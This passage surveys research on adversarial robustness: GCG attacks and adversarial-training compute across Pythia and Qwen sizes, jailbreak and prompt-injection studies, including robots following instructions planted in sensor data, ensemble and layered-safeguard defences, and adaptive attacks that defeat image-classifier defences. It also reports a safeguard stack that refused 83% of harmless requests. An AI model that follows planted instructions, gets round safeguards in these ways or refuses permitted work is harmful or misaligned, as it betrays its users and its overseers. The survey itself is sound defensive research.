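For models without safety training, the benefit of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On word length, size made no difference. On spam, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one with 124 million parameters.

Results for Qwen2.5 were similar, but the differences between sizes were smaller. Larger models resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and the Harmless task, but not on spam, and there was no clear benefit on the Helpful task. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, narrowed the gap between sizes. The Qwen2.5 models also covered a narrower range of sizes.

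Chance explains part of the unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier stage of the project, fine-tuned copies of the same Pythia models saved at slightly different moments in the last 3% of pretraining. These near-identical copies differed widely in how often attacks succeeded. The differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Comparing one small model with one large model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

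Robustness rose steadily with size only on StrongREJECT. The chat models in this test had already gone through safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the trend. They tested this idea by training the classifiers on attacks.

### Size with adversarial training

They ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. When sampling from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and attacks that still fooled the model. They also strengthened the attack from round to round.

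On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

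Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more FLOPs in total, because each example takes more computation in a larger model. A larger model therefore saves a great deal of work if people have to write the attacks by hand, but if a program can generate them with little computation, a small model reaches the same robustness with less computation in total.

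A real attacker may not use the attack that the defender trained on. Howe and colleagues therefore also tested the trained models against attacks they had not seen:

- **A weaker method.** Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, roughly in proportion to their robustness against GCG.
- **A stronger method.** Training against random tokens gave little protection against GCG. The smallest models improved most, from above 95% attack success to below 75%. The 2024 study had found the opposite, with only the larger models benefiting, so this result seems to depend on the set-up.
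- **A slightly different position.** The training attacks always put the string at the end. When the attacker put it 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their robustness. Small models improved more slowly, and some stopped improving.
- **A very different position.** When the string came at the start, no model of any size reliably kept its robustness. Howe and colleagues ran this expensive test only once per model.

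Larger models therefore generalised better from the attacks in their training to similar attacks, but not to very different ones. A provider cannot rely on a larger model to resist attacks that its safety training did not include.

### The balance between attack and defence

Both sides gain from extra compute, so Howe and colleagues compared how fast each must increase its spending. Their plot has the compute spent on adversarial training along the bottom. The vertical axis gives the compute that an attacker needs per input for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. If $D$ is the defender's compute and $A$ the attacker's, a straight line with slope $s$ on this plot means

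$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. With a slope below 1, a smaller increase is enough. If the slope were 0.5, for instance, and the defender multiplied their compute by 1,024 (ten doublings), the attacker would need to multiply theirs by only 32.

The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, and lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. A defender who keeps the same model and only trains it for longer will therefore become more vulnerable to an attacker who doubles their compute whenever the defender does. This doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending, because the defender trains once to protect every input, while the attacker's figure covers a single input.

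Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that very large models might favour the defender. A defender can enlarge the model as well as train it for longer, and the curves for larger models lie further up and to the left, where attacks need more compute relative to defence. If this shift continues, increasing both size and training could eventually force attackers to increase their compute faster than the defender does.

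### What defence costs at each size

A reanalysis of the same data, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), lets us test that idea. Canale asked how much adversarial training each Pythia model needs to reach a fixed standard. He publicly registered his method and decision rule before looking at any results, so he couldn't choose a method afterwards to get the answer he preferred.

Canale's standard was an attack success rate of at most 10% against 128 steps of GCG, confirmed at the next test, with accuracy on ordinary inputs within 2 percentage points of its starting value. His main analysis used the spam task and eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice. All 16 runs met the standard. The compute they needed grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

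$$D \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 4 times as much compute for adversarial training, or somewhere between 2.6 and 6 times.

The exponent combines two opposite effects. The number of training examples needed falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times larger needs about 38% as many. Each example takes ten times as much computation, so the total computation is about 3.8 times as large. This matches the fitted exponent to within rounding.

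Pretraining compute grows faster. All Pythia models read the same 300 billion tokens, and training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter and token, so pretraining compute rises in direct proportion to size. Adversarial training can therefore cost more in FLOPs while taking up a smaller share of the whole:

| | Smallest model | Largest model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.6 million | 2.6 billion | 340 times as many |
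| Pretraining compute | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 340 times as much |
| Adversarial training, as a share of pretraining | about 0.3% | about 0.03% | a tenth |
| Adversarial training compute | about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 34 times as much |

The result is fairly stable. Changing the standard to 5% or 20% attack success gives exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and leaving out one model size at a time gives 0.55 to 0.66. On three other tasks, the exponents are 0.35 (film reviews), 0.40 (passwords) and 0.49 (word length), though the last is too uncertain for a verdict under Canale's rule. These results are for training against GCG. No model trained only on random tokens met the standard, whatever its size.

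### Would very large models favour the defender?

Canale's exponent supports Howe and colleagues' hope, at least within the range he studied. His standard fixes the attack at 128 steps, and each step takes compute proportional to the model's size. If a defender makes the model ten times as large and trains it to the same standard, the attack takes ten times as much compute, but the adversarial training takes only four times as much. On a logarithmic plot of attack compute against adversarial training compute, the slope is therefore 1 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.7, well above the slope of 1 at which both would grow by the same factor.

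This advantage depends on leaving pretraining out of the defender's compute. Adversarial training took only 0.03% as much compute as pretraining in the largest model, so a defender who enlarges a model purely for robustness uses almost all of the compute on pretraining. If the model is ten times larger and the amount of text is fixed, pretraining compute and the attacker's compute both rise tenfold, and the slope returns to about 1. Developers often increase the text in proportion to the model, so pretraining compute rises a hundredfold and the slope falls to 0.5. The larger model also needs about ten times as much compute per ordinary query. The argument therefore works best for a provider that would build the larger model anyway because it is more capable.

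The exponent may also not hold for larger models. Canale points out that if the total cost combines parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, so a fit to small models underestimates later growth. Suppose that 99% of the cost at the smallest size grows as $N^{0.5}$ and the other 1% as $N^{1.2}$. After a thousandfold increase in size, the second part is larger than the first. The spam data show a similar slight upward bend, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

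A second experiment by Canale gives more reason for caution, because it shows that an exponent can rise within a single family of models. He trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters to correct various unwanted behaviours. The compute needed to stop models from choosing risky answers to questions about matters such as power-seeking grew as $N^{0.48}$ across all sizes, but as $N^{0.71}$ when he fitted only the models with at least 3 billion parameters. These were not attacks, and the second fit was not part of the registered plan.

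The way Howe and colleagues trained the Pythia models adds uncertainty. To spend similar compute at each size, they gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest 5, and strengthened the attack more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute needed to attack the small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to settle the matter.

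The extrapolation also assumes that the attacker works directly on the large model and uses the kind of attack that the defender trained on. An attack found on a small model and transferred to a large one does not necessarily take more computing power as the target grows. Attacks that place the string at the start of the text defeated models of every size. An eventual advantage for defenders is therefore plausible against known attacks on models that developers would build anyway, but the case for it is weak in other situations.

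### Does security peak at a certain size?

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) argues that language models become worse at security beyond a certain size. Signs of an attack are often small irregularities, such as an odd string in a web request. A large model has learned the patterns of normal text so well that it may correct the irregularity, as a reader skips over a misprint, and so lose the evidence of the attack. A small model keeps the evidence but has learned too little to interpret it. Tan and colleagues conclude that an intermediate size is best.

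They define the security information that a model of size $N$ can use as a product:

$$U(N) = K(N) \times R(N)$$

$K$ is how much the model has learned about normal data, and it rises with model size. $R$ is the share of the security-relevant information in the input that is preserved inside the model, and it supposedly falls with size. The product of a rising quantity and a falling one can peak at an intermediate size, but it does not have to. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the product form rather than deriving it. To locate the peak, they multiply a lower limit on $K$ by an upper limit on $R$, but the result is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the product.

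The theorem behind the falling $R$ also rules nothing out for the basic task of deciding whether an input is an attack. Its upper limit on $R$ falls as the model gets better at correcting irregularities, but never below 1 divided by the number of bits of information that the input carries about the security label. An input can carry at most one bit about a yes-or-no label, so the limit is always at least 1. Since $R$ is a share, it cannot exceed 1 anyway.

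In the first of two experiments, Tan and colleagues fed normal and malicious web-request values to Pythia models and measured the distance between the two groups' average internal representations. The distance shrank as the models grew. But two groups can have close averages and still be easy to tell apart, so a shorter distance does not prove that information was lost. They also compared the same numbered layers in every model, although the twelfth layer is near the end of a small network but in the first half of the largest.

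The second experiment compared twelve models on a security test with 1,000 items drawn from code, network traffic, system logs and records of AI agents' actions. Scores rose with model size and then fell. The models also differ in design and training, so the curve cannot isolate the effect of size. Tan and colleagues fitted one model separately because it had special training, and it beat the others despite being smaller.

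Both experiments measured how well a model detects attacks on other software. That matters when choosing a model to screen traffic, but neither experiment tested whether the models could withstand inputs designed to fool them. Direct attacks on Pythia do not support a peak either. In the 2024 study by Howe and colleagues, adversarially trained models of up to about a billion parameters almost always became more robust with size.

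### Evidence from newer and larger models

Studies of chat models, which have all had some safety training, find no consistent effect of size. Canale's review of earlier work reports that models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but that larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in a prompt before they copied it. Another comparison found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

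Tests in 2026 also gave mixed results. *JailBound* (2026) attacked several sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma models and found that a middle size was the most vulnerable in each family. These were the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion and the Gemma model with 12 billion. This is the opposite of what we would expect if security peaked at intermediate size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% against one with 8 billion. They succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral's model with 7 billion, so the difference between developers was much larger than the difference between the two Llama sizes.

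The same pattern is more extreme in prompt injection. In *RIPA* (2026), language models controlled robots while an attacker planted instructions in the robots' sensor data. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed the planted instructions every time, in every version of the attack. An older Llama model with 8 billion parameters resisted every attempt that openly told it to ignore its orders, but it followed planted instructions that imitated the formatting of legitimate input. The study tested only one model of each size, and the models also differed in family and safety training, so it doesn't show that large models are generally this vulnerable.

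Larger models were worse at resisting one kind of attack. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted a harmful question and a short jailbreak into the reasoning that a model writes before answering. The smallest model in every family resisted best. An attacker must be able to write into the model's reasoning, which the provider of a centralised system can prevent users from doing.

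### Capability instead of size

Parameter count is a poor measure of a modern model's capability, because newer models can do more with fewer parameters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues therefore compared models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They removed the safety training from the language models they used as attackers, then ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain each of 50 kinds of harmful output.

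More capable targets were harder to break, and more capable attackers were better at breaking them. What mattered most was the gap between the two, which Panfilov and colleagues measured as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and the target's test scores as fractions. Their typical fitted curve has the log-odds of success equal to 1.73 × $\delta$ − 0.79. An attacker that scores the same as its target then succeeds about 31% of the time. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, the rate falls to about 7%, and with the scores reversed it rises to about 72%.

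On this evidence, a more capable model is safer against today's attackers but loses the advantage as attackers get better models. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. Safety training may also explain part of the trend across the other models, because newer models tend to have both higher scores and better safeguards. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for safety training, so the study could not separate its effect from that of capability.

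Tests with human attackers show a much weaker link. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked models that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable and highly vulnerable.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, reached a similar result with expert attackers. In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had found 83% after excluding the four Llama models. The two figures are not directly comparable. Panfilov and colleagues included many weak models and used automated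 attackers that were less capable than the best targets, while the institute tested leading models against specialists who could keep trying for hours.

The institute's experts broke every model they tested, but the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards, not to more intelligent models. The difference between subjects supports this, because a model is the same size whatever the user asks about.

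## Do several models together resist better than one?

A provider can run an ensemble of several models and combine their answers instead of making one model larger. Ensembles often make fewer mistakes than their individual models on ordinary inputs. Combining models helps much less against an attacker, and how much it helps depends mostly on how the provider trains them.

### Why voting should help

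Suppose three models each label 10% of pictures wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, so one model's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two models are. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the majority is wrong on 2.8% of pictures. With five such models this falls to 0.9%, and with nine to 0.09%. Kohli (2026) traces this reasoning to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Under this theorem, if voters are independent and each does better than chance, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

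An attacker removes the independence by searching for pictures on which the mistakes coincide. If an ensemble of $k$ networks averages its members' probabilities $p_i$ for each label $y$, the result is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y \mid x)$$

The average of $k$ networks' outputs is itself the output of one large network with an ordinary gradient, so PGD works on it as on any other network. Running all $k$ networks multiplies the computation for each attack step by $k$, and does the same for each answer the provider gives.

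Attackers often do not need to target the whole group, because an input that fools one model tends to fool others. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured this with three detectors, programs that look for signs of tampering in a picture. Pictures built to get past one detector also got past the second 51% of the time and the third 92% of the time. But pictures aimed at the weakest detector fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

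He and colleagues then combined the three detectors and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. To attack the combination, the researchers treated it as a single detector whose score was the highest of the three. Fooling the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier took an average change of 0.11, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took an average change of 0.18, which is still invisible.

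Two other defences in the study, whose parts were designed to complement each other, also failed. One compared a classifier's answers on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejected the picture if the answers differed too much. The other combined the answers of a general classifier and a set of specialist classifiers on pictures of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded on every picture tried, though it needed changes 81% larger against the specialists than against an ordinary classifier.

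### One large network or two smaller ones

The components of those defences were weak to begin with. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, asked whether an ensemble of adversarially trained networks is a better use of a fixed budget than one larger network. They compared pairs of WideResNet-28-10 networks with a single, wider network that has about as many weights as a pair. The adversarial training used seven attack steps, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

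The researchers trained the pairs of networks in two ways. In separate training, each network learned from attacks on itself, and the researchers averaged the two only afterwards. In joint training, the attack targeted the average of both networks, and both learned from the pictures that fooled the average.

| System | Weights | Robust accuracy, 20 attack steps | Robust accuracy, 500 attack steps |
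|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1× | 9% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2× | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 1× | 45% | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | about 2× | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, separate adversarial training | 2× | – | 47% |
| Two networks, joint adversarial training | 2× | 52% | 52% |

With 20 attack steps, a pair of ordinary networks seems four times as robust as one. With 500 steps the advantage disappears, so averaging their outputs only slowed the attack. Two separately trained networks did no better than one wider network. Joint training added 5 percentage points for the same number of weights, so Grefenstette and colleagues attribute the gain to training the ensemble as a unit, not to ensembling itself.

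Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked the four members of a larger, jointly trained ensemble one at a time. The members' robust accuracies ranged from 24% to 44%, compared with about 50% for the four together. On clean pictures, the members were 49% to 79% accurate on their own, compared with 88% for the group. They behave more like parts of one network than like four independent classifiers. Each member may be more confident on the pictures it handles robustly and so have more influence on the average there, but the researchers did not test this.

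The gain was also small, and adding more networks did little to increase it. Under 20 attack steps, four jointly trained networks did about as well as two. Better training data has since improved robustness far more. In 2023, a single WideResNet-28-10 trained on generated images reached 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A 2024 defence promised much larger gains without any adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble out of a single network in three steps:

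1. Make copies of the 32-by-32 picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. Add random noise, a small random shift and slight random changes of contrast and colour to each copy. Stack the four copies into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three.
2. Run a network called ResNet152 on the stack. A simple one-layer classifier attached to each intermediate layer makes its own guess from what that layer has computed.
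3. Combine the guesses by a voting rule called CrossMax.

The second step rests on an experiment that attacked different layers of a network. When an attack on the final output made the network label a dog as a car, classifiers attached to the earlier layers mostly still labelled it a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on the late layers. This suggests that different layers make different mistakes, but each attack targeted only one layer, and an attacker who knows about the ensemble will target all of them at once.

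CrossMax is meant to stop one badly fooled classifier from outweighing the rest. Each classifier gives every class a score. CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, so that its top class scores 0. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any classifier now gives that class. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third-highest when the classifiers are layers of one network. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

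In this invented example, two classifiers see a dog and an attacker has badly fooled the third:

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Classifier 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Classifier 3 (fooled) | 0 | 20 |
| Plain average | 3 | 8.3 |
| CrossMax (median) | 0 | −2 |

A single extreme score makes the plain average favour "car". After the first subtraction, the third classifier's scores are −20 for "dog" and 0 for "car", so its original score of 20 for "car" counts no more than any other classifier's first choice. The second subtraction changes nothing here, and the medians favour "dog".

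Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested CrossMax on an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. With plain averaging, the ensemble's robust accuracy fell to about 0% at an attack budget of 8/255. At 4/255, a plain median kept 4% and CrossMax kept 22%, but reversing the order of CrossMax's two subtractions gave 0%.

The full defence, which used three copies of the layered ensemble, had a reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, above the leaderboard records of 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test pictures, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. People could also recognise the target class in the changes that attacks made to the pictures, which seemed to be further evidence of real robustness.

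### The re-evaluation

An adaptive attack removed most of this robustness. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, at the same budget of 8/255. They attacked a demonstration version of the defence, which may explain why their starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below 72%. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017 has 44% robust accuracy.

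Two parts of the defence, the randomness and the vote, had masked the gradient. The randomness did so because the noise and shifts differ on every run. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's setting for random defences, but that setting runs only two attacks, both of which follow gradients, so it does little to overcome the masking caused by the vote.

CrossMax keeps only the third-highest classifier score for each class and discards most of the information about the others, so the gradient mainly shows how to change that one score. Once the attacker has raised it, another classifier's score may become the third-highest, and the next step has to go in a new direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as an advantage. It makes the search harder, but pictures that fool the ensemble still exist within the budget.

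Zhang and colleagues got past both obstacles with standard adaptive techniques. The usual way to handle randomness is Expectation over Transformation. When a vote hides most of its members, an attacker can follow the gradient of a smoother rule, such as a plain average, and check the resulting picture against the real defence. The recognisable changes were weak evidence of robustness, since a model can produce them and still be easy to fool.

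The first version of the re-evaluation contained an error and reported robust accuracy near zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each allowed to change every pixel value by up to 8. Each round measured that limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes added up. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the largest change was about 16 after two rounds and 31 after four, and could reach 160 after twenty, which can obscure the picture with noise. Fort reported the problem in December 2024, and the researchers acknowledged it within days.

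The correction raised accuracy from near zero to 11% and 14%, so the defence provides some robustness, but far less than its creators had claimed. Fort also attacked a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of the network, and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within the proper limit. This figure, which he calls preliminary, is less than half the original 48% and about half the leaderboard record of the time.

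Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and they agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. Two pictures are too few to estimate how often this happens. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed pictures whose labels no longer fitted, robust accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points, far less than the 51 points that Fort's defence lost on CIFAR-10.

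The defence tried to get robustness from the way a system combines its guesses. We can learn little from its failure about whether more computing power helps, because the defence used little extra computing power. Training included no attacks, except in the versions with a light round of adversarial training. The single-network version needs only one pass per answer and a small amount of extra work for the layer classifiers.

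### Other ensembles of image classifiers

Choosing between members at random has failed in a similar way. A randomised ensemble uses one randomly chosen network for each query, so an answer takes no more computation than with a single network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested a randomised pair that had seemed clearly more robust than one adversarially trained network at equal FLOPs, even under an adaptive form of PGD. A stronger attack greatly reduced the pair's robust accuracy across five network designs.

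Ensembles whose members are forced to do different work have resisted attacks better. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) gave each member its own way of dividing the classes into two groups. Each class then corresponds to a pattern of answers, and the system picks the class whose pattern fits best, so it can still be right when a few members are wrong. They found these ensembles more robust than ordinary ones under adaptive attacks, and adversarial training of the ensemble improved them further. They also concluded that most earlier ensemble defences remained vulnerable to such attacks.

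In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) returned to joint adversarial training. When they train one member, they give more weight to pictures on which the other members disagree, because these lie close to the boundary where the group's answer could change. Their method reached 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.72% on CIFAR-100. The six earlier ensemble methods they compared it with scored between 34.7% and 47.7% on CIFAR-10, and three of these scored lower than Mądry and colleagues' single network, which reached 44%.

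Li and colleagues' result is the best in that comparison, but it does not show that an ensemble beats a single network with the same compute. By 2020, one large network trained only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures had reached 56.8%, though the networks differ in size, so this comparison is rough. Li and colleagues also used only standard attacks, and ruling out gradient masking would require an attack tailored to their method. Masking is less likely than in the 2024 defence because their ensemble averages its members' outputs without randomness or an unusual vote.

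### Panels of language models

A provider could also ask several language models the same question and take the majority answer, but language models make many of the same mistakes even without an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, so a panel of models owned by independent parties may be somewhat more varied. But the most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

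Kohli calculated how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. If $k$ models have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent voters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their average correlation was 0.391. The formula gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would provide only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

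The nine models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, while the best single model reached 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related tasks, the best model beat the group by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving the more accurate models more weight recovered little of the loss, because reweighting the votes cannot add information to them.

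The pattern was similar on questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not resistance to attack, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a jailbreak would defeat every model in a panel. But they undermine the assumption that models from different developers fail independently, and an attacker would look for inputs on which the models fail together.

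### Stacks of safeguards

Language-model providers more often combine different safeguards than different copies of the main model. For example, a filter may check the prompt before the model answers, and a guard classifier may check the answer. An attack must then get past every layer. If two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

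$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s results, counting each attack it lets through as 1 and each attack it stops as 0.

If two layers each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. At a correlation of 1 it is 20%, so the second layer adds nothing.

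In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used this formula to study seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They were two text filters, two probes that read the model's internal values, a system prompt that encourages refusals, a vote over scrambled copies of the prompt, and a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters. An automated attacker that knew the defences tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful output. Without safeguards, it succeeded 74% of the time.

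| Safeguards | Attack success, strongest member alone | Attack success, combination | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| Text filter and scrambled copies | 65% | 66% | 59% |
| All except the guard classifier | 65% | 57% | 47% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. The six safeguards other than the guard classifier, when combined, did about 7 percentage points better than the best of the six alone. Adding all six to the guard classifier made no measurable difference.

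The predictions in the last column count an attack as successful only if it beat every member of the stack in separate tests. This overstates the stack's resistance, because the automated search sometimes fails by chance. A single run against the unprotected model succeeded on 74% of the requests. The successes of two such runs had a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both would succeed on only about 67%. A provider that combined two safeguards that do nothing could mistake this drop for a benefit.

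Stacking also caused many false refusals. The unprotected model refused 8% of a set of harmless requests, the guard classifier alone raised this to 26%, and the full stack refused 83%. In a second set of harmless requests, the stack refused 398 of 400. The stack therefore stopped nearly all attacks but was of very little use. The guard classifier was also weaker against another kind of attacker. A language model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded against it 19% of the time.

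Four of the seven safeguards hardly affected the attack prompts, so the experiment is better evidence about adding weak layers than about combining strong ones. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo (2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found more benefit from combinations. No single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection and barely reduced the model's usefulness. In these tests, attackers could send only one message per conversation and had no access to the model's weights.

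A layered defence has also kept an advantage against an attacker that adapts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared four defences on two models. The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both, and not because it refused more often. Letting the attacker try again raised success rates by 8 to 40 percentage points across the defences and models. On the Qwen model, most of the increase remained even when the attacker never saw the responses, so repeated attempts alone weakened the defences.

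## Does cleaning the input first stop attacks?

A provider can also use extra computing power on each input before the model answers. Input purification alters a picture to remove whatever an attacker may have added, then passes the cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier. A related approach, model adaptation, instead adjusts the network's weights or intermediate values to suit the picture. Both repeat some calculation for every picture, often dozens of times, but the provider can usually protect an existing model without retraining it.

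### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10, seven that purify the input and two that adapt the model. The table gives inference time as a multiple of the base classifier's, and its last column gives the base classifier's robust accuracy without the defence. The attack budget was 8/255, except for the defence with 59 times the inference time, which was tested at 2/255.

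| What the defence does | Inference time | Claimed | Re-tested | Base classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the picture's features through an equation that settles at a stable point | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the picture in one step, learned together with the classifier | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
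| Changes the picture until a detector finds fewer signs of attack | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Pushes against the first answer, on the theory that wrong answers give way more easily | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects the network's intermediate values | 59× | 50% (34.5% when repeated) | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model, in ten separate runs | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
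| Restores structure typical of natural pictures, by comparison with other pictures | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Changes the picture until two altered copies get similar answers | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five base classifiers that were already robust improved, and four became weaker by 1 to 5.5 percentage points, though some of these losses are too small to mean much. The defence that used 46 times the computation made no clear difference to two other robust classifiers. Croce and colleagues ran the defence that used 407 times the computation on smaller batches of pictures than its designers did, which may have weakened it.

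The other four base classifiers had almost no robustness on their own. Three of the defences added about 4 to 6 percentage points, and only the denoiser that used 176 times the computation added much more. It reached 33.7%, which is still below the 44% reached by Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

Several of the original tests used attacks developed against the base classifier and then transferred to the defended system. AutoAttack is poorly suited to this because it returns the original picture whenever its attack fails, so if the base classifier is robust, most of the transferred pictures are unaltered. When Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest failed attempts instead, the measured accuracy of the defence that uses twice the computation fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

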